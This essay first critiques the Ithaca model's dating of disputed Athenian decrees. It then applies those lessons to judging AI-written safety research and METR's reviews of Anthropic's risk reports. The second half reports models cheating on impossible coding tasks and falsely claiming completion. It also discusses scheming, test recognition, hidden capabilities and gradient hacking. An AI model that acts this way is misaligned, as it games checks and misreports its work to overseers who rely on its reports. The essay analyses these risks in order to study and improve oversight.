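Ithaca is an AI model that estimates when and where ancient Greek inscriptions were written. Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues (2022), in *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks*, gave it a group of Athenian decrees whose disputed dates are part of a long argument about the city's empire. It dated them to 421 BC on average and none before 433 BC, while an older convention put them no later than 446/5. (Athenian years ran from summer to summer, so 446/5 began in mid-446.) Nobody can look up the right dates, so the claim is a good test case for the whole procedure.

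### Why 25 years matter

In 478 BC many Greek cities joined an alliance against Persia under Athenian leadership. Members supplied ships or paid tribute. Athens moved the treasury to its own Acropolis in 454, and fighting with Persia stopped around 450, but Athens kept collecting tribute. The alliance had become an empire, which lasted until Sparta defeated Athens in 404.

The decrees are decisions of the Athenian citizens' Assembly, carved on stone slabs. About 230 survive from the last fifty years of the empire (Lambert 2017, *Two Inscribed Documents of the Athenian Empire*). One sets terms for Chalkis, a city on the nearby island of Euboea that had revolted. It requires every man of military age in the city to swear to "obey the Athenian People" or lose his civic rights and property (*Athenian relations with Chalkis*, translation in Attic Inscriptions Online). Another, known as Kleinias'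 decree, tightened the collection of tribute with sealed records and commissioners who pursued cities that had not paid.

If such decrees date from the early 440s, Athens was treating its allies as subjects in the time of the statesman Pericles, as soon as the Persian threat had passed. If they date from the 420s, they look more like the measures of a city short of money during its war with Sparta, which began in 431. Athens collected about 350 to 400 talents of tribute a year before the war, and in 425/4 it raised the total it demanded to roughly 1,460 talents or more.

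### The shape of one letter

Few Athenian decrees from before the late 420s BC name the archon, the official whose name identified the year, so specialists dated many of them by letter shapes. The letter sigma (Σ) had an older form with three strokes instead of four, and the accepted rule was that no Athenian public document with the older form was later than 446/5. From the early 1960s, the historian Harold Mattingly argued that many of these decrees belonged in the 420s. A review in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review calls this a "lonely crusade" and describes firm resistance from leading specialists.

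Mattingly's best evidence was a worn stone inscribed with a treaty between Athens and the Sicilian city of Egesta. The inscription has the older sigma, and editors had long dated it to 458/7 by reading the archon's name as Habron. In 1990 researchers used enhanced photographs and laser scanning to read the end of the name as "-iphon", which fits Antiphon, the archon of 418/7. Alan Henry objected that nobody could be completely certain of the reading, and that the sigma rule should stand until it was disproved beyond dispute. Mattingly answered Henry in *What Are the Right Dating Criteria for Fifth-Century Attic Texts?* (1999).

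The rule allowed no exceptions, so one reliable reading of a later date is enough to refute it. Lambert regards it as refuted. Stephen Tracy, who identifies individual stonecutters by their lettering, also rejects it. According to BMCR's 2018 review of his book, *Athenian Lettering of the Fifth Century B.C.*, Tracy thinks that after the middle of the century each cutter chose which form of sigma to use.

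Refuting the rule removes a reason for the early dates, but proving the late ones takes evidence about each decree. Kleinias' decree mentions a cow and a suit of armor that every ally had to send to Athens, a duty that a decree of 425/4 had recently imposed on all of them. Lambert therefore places Kleinias' decree in the mid-420s. But he keeps a decree about the city of Erythrai in the late 450s, and thinks 446 more likely than 424/3 for the decree about Chalkis.

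### How Ithaca dates a text

Assael and colleagues built a collection of 78,608 Greek inscriptions, written between the seventh century BC and the fifth century AD, and held back 7,811 for testing. Ithaca takes each text as input both as letters and as whole words, because damage often destroys part of a word. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, then calculates how the parts of the text relate to one another.

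For the date, the model divides its probability among the 160 decades from 800 BC to AD 800. During training, an inscription that scholars date to 300–250 BC counts as a 20% chance for each of five decades. Training reduces the mismatch between these target shares and the model's predictions:

Mismatch = sum over decades of target share × log(target share ÷ predicted share)

The published date of 424 BC for Kleinias' decree is the average of the distribution Ithaca predicted, so the date is less exact than it looks and matches the revised date of 425/4 partly by luck.

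The researchers took the disputed decrees out of the collection before training the version that dated them. They list 17 excluded records and another 26 that cover new editions, additional fragments and duplicates. This was sensible, because a leftover duplicate could have given the model the traditional date.

### Checking the paper's figures

| Figure in the paper | What it measures | Result of checking it |
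|---|---|---|
| 29.3 years | Ithaca's average distance from the accepted date range | Another passage gives 28.7 |
| 3 years | The median distance | The distance is zero anywhere inside the accepted range, which can be very long |
| 144.4 years | The average distance for people who dated texts by personal names alone | It covers only 142 attributions. One caption calls Ithaca's distance 2.2 times lower, but the figures give 4.9 |
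| 27 years | The average distance between the traditional and revised dates of the disputed decrees | It measures error only if the revised dates are right |
| 5 years | The average distance between Ithaca's dates and the revised ones | The same applies |

The paper also calls 425/4 an "earlier" date for Kleinias' decree than the traditional 448/7, although it is later. None of these slips affects the main result.

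The gap between the median and the average is more important. If half of the predictions are within 3 years of the accepted range and the overall average is 29.3, the other half must miss by an average of at least 55.6 years:

(29.3 − 0.5 × 3) ÷ 0.5 = 55.6

Ithaca dated the Chalkis decree to 420 BC, 26 years after the traditional date. An error of that size would be normal for this model.

The 5-year figure is also weaker evidence than it seems. The revised dates are 425/4 for Kleinias' decree, 424/3 for Chalkis and 418 for Egesta. Someone who dated all three to 421 without reading them would be within four years each time. The close match therefore doesn't show that Ithaca can tell one decree's date from another's.

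### What the claim rests on

The question can be answered in principle, but only decree by decree. Radiocarbon can't date carved stone, though a legible archon's name can fix the year, as the new reading of the Egesta treaty appears to do. For the Chalkis decree, the surviving evidence favors one date but doesn't settle the question.

Ithaca's evidence is the wording of the decrees. It saw transcriptions, so the shape of the sigma could not influence it directly. To get from wording to a date, the argument needs three assumptions:

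- The language of Athenian decrees changed measurably between the 440s and the 420s.
- The dates attached to the other inscriptions are mostly right.
- Enough decrees from both periods remained in the training collection for the model to learn the difference.

Some of the wording is also modern. Where a stone is broken, editors propose the missing words, and the researchers kept these proposals in the collection to have more text. An editor who thinks a decree belongs to a certain decade may fill the gaps with phrases from that decade, and a model could then recover the editor's opinion from the text.

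Ithaca can highlight the words that most influenced its date for an inscription. On an Athenian inscription about the expedition to Sicily, these included the name of the general Nikias, and the model's date of 413 BC fell within the accepted range. The paper shows no such highlighting for any of the disputed decrees, so a reader can't see which words most influenced the model's dates in the 420s.

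### Is Ithaca independent of the scholars?

Assael and colleagues write that Ithaca's dates "independently align" with the recent scholarship. They also discuss the danger of circular reasoning, since Ithaca learned from dates and restorations that scholars had proposed. They reply that this would be circular only if they presented Ithaca's output as a single objective answer, and they see it instead as a set of possibilities for a historian to consider. That is a reasonable defense of a research tool, but not of the claim that its predictions overturn the conventional dates.

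Lambert notes that the standard edition of Athenian inscriptions follows the old sigma rule and dates many texts too early. If Ithaca still learned from some of those dates, they should have pushed its estimates earlier, which makes a late result more impressive.

Other influences could have pushed the AI toward the 420s. Removing the disputed group also removed many of the decrees labeled as mid-century, so the closest remaining parallels may have been mostly later. Lambert makes a similar point against Mattingly, who argued that phrases in the Chalkis decree had better parallels in the 420s. Most of the relevant surviving texts date from the 420s or later, so parallels from those years are easy to find even for an older decree.

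Ithaca's prediction may also rely on evidence that historians had already used. The dated decree of 425/4 does not appear on the list of excluded texts, and it mentions the same cow and armor as Kleinias' decree. If the prediction was based on that overlap, the model's date and Lambert's rest on the same piece of evidence.

The decrees are also not independent. According to the Chalkis decree, its oath follows the one for Eretria, another city on Euboea, and a fragment usually identified as the Eretrian oath contains some of the same wording. The model could therefore be misled about both decrees for the same reason.

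### What the older date predicts

Thucydides, who lived through Athens' war with Sparta and wrote its history, describes a revolt on Euboea in 446. Pericles crushed it, expelled the people of Hestiaia and reached agreements with the rest of the island. If the Chalkis decree belongs to that settlement, it should contain terms for a city that Athens had decided to spare. It does contain such terms, including an Athenian promise not to expel the Chalkidians. Lambert also finds no sign in it of the wartime pressure that is plain in the tribute decree of 425/4.

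The case for 424/3 relies on scattered hints. A later historian, Philochoros, mentions a campaign against Euboea that year, though Thucydides does not. A comedy from early 424 contains a joke about inciting the Chalkidians to revolt. The decree also names Hierokles, probably the oracle expert whom comic playwrights mocked in the late 420s, but he could have been active for 25 years.

An overseer should also consider dates between 446 and the 420s. Without the sigma rule, the disputed decrees don't all have to belong to one or the other, and Tracy dates one stonecutter of the period to between 440/39 and 432/1.

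We can't tell from the paper whether Ithaca would still have dated the Chalkis decree to 420 if the decree were really from 446. The paper gives one error figure for Greek inscriptions of all kinds and none for securely dated Athenian decrees of the mid-fifth century. The model trained on many Athenian texts, since, as Verdict points out, Attica, the region around Athens, supplied by far the largest share of the collection. But good results on dated texts carry over to disputed ones only if the two are alike, and the disputed decrees come from a period with few securely dated examples.

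Researchers could train Ithaca without the few Athenian decrees of the 440s and 430s whose dates are secure, such as the settlement with the island of Samos in 439, and see whether it dates them too late. They could also train two copies of the model, one with the traditional dates for the rest of the disputed group and one with the revised dates, and have both date the Chalkis decree. If the answers differed by 20 years, the prediction would depend mainly on which scholars' dates the model was trained on.

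### How the odds move

Bayes factors can show how much Ithaca's result should change an overseer's mind. The numbers below are illustrative judgments, because neither Lambert nor Assael and colleagues give any.

The estimate for the Chalkis decree starts from even odds between 446 and the 420s. The fit with Thucydides' account of 446 seems about six times as likely if the decree dates from that year. The mention of Hierokles seems about twice as likely if the decree dates from the 420s. The odds of the 420s are then 1 × 1/6 × 2 = 1/3, a probability of 25%. For Kleinias' decree, the cow and armor favor the 420s by perhaps 9 to 1, a probability of 90%.

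Now add Ithaca. Suppose that it has a 90% chance of giving a late date to a decree from the 420s and a 10% chance of giving one to a decree from the 440s. Its Bayes factor is then 9. But there is also some chance, *s*, that the remaining training texts would have led it to a late date whatever the truth. As in the earlier calculation for a shared assumption, the factor becomes:

(*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.9) ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.1)

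| Chance of a late date whatever the truth | Bayes factor | Chalkis in the 420s | Kleinias' decree in the 420s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Ithaca | – | 25% | 90% |
| 0% | 9 | 75% | 99% |
| 20% | 3.3 | 52% | 97% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 37% | 94% |
| 80% | 1.2 | 28% | 91% |

If Ithaca's dating were fully independent evidence, it would reverse the verdict on the Chalkis decree. If there is a 50% chance that the late date was built into the model, 446 remains the better answer. The verdict on Kleinias' decree hardly changes, because the other evidence is already strong. Even these figures give Ithaca generous weight for Kleinias' decree, since the model may have relied on the same cow and armor as the other evidence.

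Multiplying the factors for all 21 predictions in the paper would be a serious mistake, because a bias in the training texts would affect the whole group at once. Even a factor of 1.7 for each prediction would grow to nearly 100,000.

### Aeneas and later responses

Much of the same team later published Aeneas, a model for Latin inscriptions. *Contextualizing Ancient Texts with Generative Neural Networks* (Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues, 2025) reports that Aeneas's dates are on average 13 years from the accepted date ranges. Because Aeneas works on Latin, this result doesn't test Ithaca's Athenian dates.

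Aeneas also finds parallels, meaning other inscriptions with similar wording, purpose or setting. These make its work easier to check, because historians can read them and judge whether they are relevant. In a trial with 23 historians, participants found the parallels useful starting points in 90% of cases, and their confidence in key tasks rose by 44%. Greater confidence is an improvement only if accuracy also rises, as it did in restoring texts and identifying where they came from. On those tasks, historians working with Aeneas outperformed both the model and historians working alone.

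The team also tried Aeneas on the *Res Gestae*, the emperor Augustus's account of his own achievements. Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025) reports that the predicted dates had a small peak in the last decade BC and a larger one between AD 10 and 20, matching the two main scholarly views. The model may have just absorbed the debate, but a historian can still learn more from two peaks than from one average. For the disputed Athenian decrees, the 2022 paper lists only averages, so a reader can't tell whether Ithaca assigned a substantial probability to the 440s.

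Outside reactions to Aeneas have been cautious. The writer Jason Colavito told Whalen, a reporter for The Debrief, that it can suggest likely lines of research, but that results described as useful starting points are not necessarily definitive or even accurate.

In course slides from 2024, Assael still presents Ithaca's dates for the Athenian decrees as more accurate than the traditional ones, off by 5 years rather than 27. That comparison treats the revised dates as correct, but specialists disagree about some of them. The paper cites P. J. Rhodes's *After the Three-Bar Sigma Controversy* (2008) for its revised dates, yet Lambert lists Rhodes among the experts who were not convinced by 424/3 for the Chalkis decree. In 2008 Rhodes also preferred a date of about 447 for a decree on the city of Kolophon, though in 2014 he leaned toward 428/7. Attic Inscriptions Online still dates the Chalkis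 decree to "446/5 (or 424/3?)".

### The verdict

Ithaca's claim is partly right, but most of the evidence for it comes from earlier work by historians. It is about 80% to 95% likely that more than half of the disputed decrees date from after 446/5. The main evidence is the Egesta treaty, the research on stonecutters and the contents of decrees such as Kleinias'. The Chalkis decree is about 25% to 40% likely to date from the 420s.

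Ithaca dated none of the decrees before 433. The probability that all its dates are right can't be higher than the probability of its least likely date, so it is at most about 40%. The Erythrai decree probably lowers that further. For the decrees the paper names, the list of excluded records uses the same numbers as the standard edition, which suggests that the Erythrai decree was in the group. If Lambert is right to date it to the late 450s, Ithaca's date is at least 17 years too late.

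A missing stone could help settle the date of the Chalkis decree. The left edge of the surviving slab looks as if it once stood tight against another slab, which Lambert suggests may have carried the treaty itself, headed by the name of the Council's secretary. Secretaries then served for only a tenth of a year, so if the same name appeared in a dated inscription, it could date the decree to within weeks. A secretary from 424/3 would make the late date almost certain and mean that Ithaca had made a correct prediction before anyone knew the answer. One from 446/5 would show that the model can misdate a well-preserved Athenian decree by about 25 years, and would cast doubt on its dates for the rest of the group.

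## Judging AI-written safety research

A company that wants to release a powerful new AI system most needs to know whether the system would cause a disaster if it had the chance, but nobody can safely test this directly. The company also has less time than historians dating an Athenian decree, who can wait for the missing stone to turn up because a wrong date harms nobody. Developers have to infer the system's behavior from indirect evidence, and AI systems now do part of the research that produces this evidence.

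The evidence includes honesty tests, readings of a model's internal activity, and experiments on "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. Each result supports a conclusion only when combined with a background assumption. For example, a model that never lies in 500 tests is probably honest in real use if it behaves the same way there as in tests, but the tests alone can't establish that it does.

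The developers can copy a model and run new tests on it whenever they like, which gives them an advantage over archaeologists, who cannot create another Neanderthal to study. But a future action has left no traces, so the developers have to look for something that already exists, such as a hidden goal, and predict what it would lead to.

### How honest AI researchers could get safety wrong

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, examines a popular plan for making very powerful AI safe. Under this plan, an AI system called Agent N helps people with alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. The work ends in an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next system, Agent N+1, is not scheming. Scheming here means covertly and strategically pursuing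 a hidden objective. If the estimate is high enough, the developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2.

Bowkis and colleagues worry that this plan could produce research that is honest and convincing but contains serious errors that nobody notices, so the developers would believe they had succeeded. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail, in which Agent N sabotages the research or nobody finds a way to make Agent N+1 safe.

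Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, which have a clear test of success, from fuzzy tasks, which don't. People can judge some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as saying whether a photograph shows a bus, but their judgment is systematically wrong on others. Bowkis and colleagues think safety research depends on at least two fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge: deciding what a test result implies about a model's behavior outside the test, and combining many related results into one probability.

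Research that looks clear-cut also requires judgment. An AI that searches another model for bad behavior has to choose which behaviors to look for, build situations that might provoke them, and interpret what the model does. A reviewer who sees only the final count of failures may not notice if the AI made a poor choice at one of these steps.

The paper makes an argument and reports no experiments of its own. It cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished such a task in 29% of samples. Those figures show that models produced misleading work, but because researchers caught it, the figures provide little evidence about errors that escape notice. Studies that plant errors or hold back the right answers provide better evidence. In the *Tampered ML* test, for example, even the best AI judges failed to pick the sounder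 of two experimental designs about a fifth of the time.

### Ten papers with one hidden assumption

To illustrate the problem of combining evidence, Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers by Agent N. Each gives some evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming, and together they seem to make scheming very unlikely. But all ten might assume that the "persona selection model" is the right way to understand AI behavior. Roughly, this is the theory that training picks out one humanlike character from the many that a language model has learned to imitate. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers could be misleading, even if none contains a mistake in its data or reasoning.

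They give no figures, but invented ones show how much is at stake. Suppose the overseer starts with a 20% probability that Agent N+1 is scheming, which is odds of 1 to 4, and each paper reports a result that is twice as likely if it isn't. If the papers are independent:

Odds of scheming = 1/4 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/4,096, a probability of about 0.02%

Now suppose that, after reading the papers, the overseer sees a 10% chance that the shared theory is false. In that case the papers reveal nothing and the risk is still 20%:

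Probability of scheming = 0.9 × 0.02% + 0.1 × 20% = about 2%

The risk is about 2%, more than 80 times higher than it seemed. Another thousand papers that rely on the theory would barely change it, because almost all of the risk comes from the theory being wrong. Research that reduced the chance that the theory is wrong from 10% to 1% would lower the risk to about 0.2%.

The overseer can do this calculation only after noticing the assumption, and in the example nobody has. Comparing the papers two at a time may not help, because a group of papers can be linked even when no two of them are, as Bowkis and colleagues point out. For example, there might be four equally likely outcomes for three papers: all three are wrong, only the first is, only the second is, or only the third is. Each paper is wrong half the time, and learning that one is wrong doesn't change the probability that either of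 the others is. Yet all three are wrong together 25% of the time, twice as often as three independent papers would be.

The links can also change suddenly. Many papers might assume that a model can't do gradient hacking, which means influencing how training changes it. If Agent N+1 learned to do this, all those papers would fail at the same time.

An overseer could ask an AI to choose a few key papers, but would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing Bayesian belief networks from safety engineering. These diagrams record how the probability of one statement depends on others. They make known connections easier to handle, but can't include an assumption nobody has thought of.

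### Judging the output or the process

The plan they criticize draws partly on the work of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is more hopeful about it. In a 2025 essay on whether alignment research can be safely automated, Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that made it. An overseer can check a paper's data and argument, or can examine how developers trained the AI, how well it has done on similar problems, and what its internal activity shows. People rely on the process whenever they accept a calculator's answer to a sum they could not do themselves. The Herculaneum scroll readers used both kinds of evaluation, since specialists checked the Greek and the organizers knew how little of the papyrus the models processed at once.

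Carlsmith also separates empirical research from conceptual research by how people can check it. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it counts as empirical here because it made predictions that physicists could test. Research is conceptual when neither experiments nor formal proofs help much, as in a lot of philosophy and speculation about the future. Carlsmith thinks much of alignment research is closer to biology than to philosophy. Human judgment has a decent record in sciences like biology, and companies that want to sell AI for scientific work have a commercial reason to work out how to check it.

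That suggests automating empirical safety research first and using it to improve the evaluation of everything else. AI systems could, for example, test which forms of debate help judges, measure when training on easily checked questions carries over to harder ones, and build better tools for reading a model's internal activity. By the time people needed AI to do the most philosophical work, they would have better ways to judge it.

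Critics reply that empirical research already depends on ideas that experiments don't supply. Suppose one method finds that nerve cells reabsorb a chemical signal in about 1 millisecond and another finds about 10. Repeating both experiments would confirm both numbers without explaining the difference. The faster method might have measured how soon the chemical left the gap between the cells, rather than how soon the cells reabsorbed it. Carlsmith answers that an experiment can test this explanation once somebody proposes it. That is true, but an overseer who can check an AI's claim that a paper has overlooked something may still have no way to check the harder claim that it has overlooked nothing.

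Evaluating the process has a similar gap. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI whose job is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. Such designs are hard to grade, so developers might instead train the AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope the skill carries over. But if those tests don't measure honesty, the AI will learn to predict a flawed measure.

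The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Carlsmith accepts that safety research may turn out to be inherently harder to automate than research that makes AI more capable, and argues that it is important to be able to slow AI development down. Most of the studies that Bowkis and colleagues propose are experiments of the kind Carlsmith wants to automate first. The two sides disagree mainly about how much we can learn from those experiments. Carlsmith's case looks stronger as advice on what to do first, but Bowkis and colleagues have the better argument about the final assessment. Someone still has to decide what all the experiments imply about a system that nobody has yet used for real work, and may have to get it right the first time.

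### Where the comparison with fossils fails

Training an AI on reviewers' feedback can reduce the number of errors in its research while making the remaining ones harder to find. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors that reviewers each have a 90% chance of catching, and 100 subtler ones that each have a 10% chance of being caught. If training removes every error that reviewers catch, 10 obvious errors and 90 subtle ones remain. The total has halved, but reviewers would catch only 18% of the remaining errors, compared with 50% of the original ones.

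Archaeologists have faced a similar problem with forgeries, which people also made to win approval. The precedent isn't encouraging, because the forged Piltdown fossil took about 40 years to expose.

Reviewers know that human researchers favor their own theories, and that a specialist in compression may see compression in an ambiguous image. But an AI may make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a research agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model taking it. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that. Models can also recognize who wrote a text from clues too subtle for people to notice, so a model could recognize a test even if the file name were neutral.

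The number of papers matters too. Suppose ten of 100 papers contain a serious error and reviewers catch eight of them, so two get through. If AI writes 10,000 papers with the same error rate, and hurried reviewers catch only half of the bad ones, 500 get through. Papers by copies of one model are also likely to share errors, as different models often do. In time, some papers may rest on arguments that no human can follow.

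The most serious difference is that people may discover errors in safety research too late. Physicists long believed that light traveled through an invisible medium, the ether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. It took roughly 90 years to establish that the "Red Lady" was a man. Those delays were tolerable, but an overoptimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. Some errors are less serious, since a mistake about a weak system may cause only a minor incident that teaches developers something. The concern is greatest once a single failure could be irreversible.

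### Which methods still work

Breaking an argument into parts works well for the parts that someone can check, and in some ways it works better for AI research than for archaeology. An excavation can't be repeated because it destroys what it digs through, but a reviewer with access to the model and code can rerun an AI experiment. The reviewer should choose at random which experiments to rerun, but will still miss any errors they can't recognize.

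Comparing rival explanations also still works for AI-written safety research. The main rival to "this model is safe" is often "this model recognizes tests and behaves well in them". A high score on an obvious test is about equally likely under both explanations, so its Bayes factor is close to 1. Records of routine work are more useful.

The overseer should still test whether papers are independent, as with answers that agree. The overseer should start by counting all the papers from one model as a single source, and give extra weight to work that does not rely on the assumption those papers share.

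Cases with known answers are harder to find for safety research than for stone tools. Bowkis and colleagues propose two sources. One is questions that an expert can judge easily but a nonexpert can't, which let researchers test whether AI help brings the nonexpert closer to the expert's answer. The other is research that people finished after the AI's training cutoff. They also suggest a contest in which one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. This would show which errors get past reviewers, but only among those the first team thought to plant. Nobody has known-answer cases for the final judgment of whether an extremely powerful system is safe, because no such systems are already known to be safe or unsafe.

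The overseer cannot rely on waiting for later discoveries, so it has to make time to correct mistakes. A developer could start with uses it can reverse, and release the system more widely only after outsiders have tried to refute the assessment.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outside reviewers already judge safety claims from indirect evidence, some of which the public can't see. In an August 14, 2026 report on the risks from its models, Claude's developer Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

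Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this part of its case on eight claims. One is that severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. Four arguments support this claim, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and its tests of them. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" if they are fairly independent, but models that recognize tests could weaken more than one of them, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but this can't replace an outside review because Claude may share the blind spots of the models under review.

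METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its own judgment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on trust in the safeguards or the alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

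It is reasonable to accept the conclusion and reject much of the argument, because a catastrophe needs several things to go wrong:

Risk = chance of dangerous misalignment × chance that the model could cause a catastrophe × chance that safeguards fail

Each chance here assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first is 30% and the last 50%, both alarmingly high. If the model has a 0.1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the risk is still only 0.015%. If a later model's chance is 20%, the risk rises to 3%, with the other chances unchanged. An assessment that depends on limited capabilities therefore becomes outdated as models improve. METR had relied partly on limited capabilities a year earlier, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The argument also assumes that models aren't hiding what they can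 do, and Anthropic acknowledges that they might be.

Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that the methods behind the low rating would have revealed a higher risk, so the rating is limited evidence that the risk is low. For example, if Anthropic's process would rate the risk as low 95% of the time when it is low and 60% of the time when it isn't, a low rating multiplies the odds that the risk is low by only about 1.6 (the Bayes factor).

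Examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version led METR's reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A company may have good reasons to keep material confidential, but it also has an interest in the outcome of a review, so readers should not assume that what it withholds resembles what it publishes. Anthropic could also have vetoed or cut METR's review. It made no cuts, and the reviewers say that its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions.

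In an earlier review of an Anthropic report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only that evidence. It agreed because of its own testing and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The lack of reports is useful evidence to the extent that people would have noticed and discussed such a change.

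The November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research went further into confidential material, so readers could check less of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help competitors. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't evaluate an assessment like this directly, so they have to judge the process by who the reviewers were, what they saw, and what the company could remove. METR helps by including a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.
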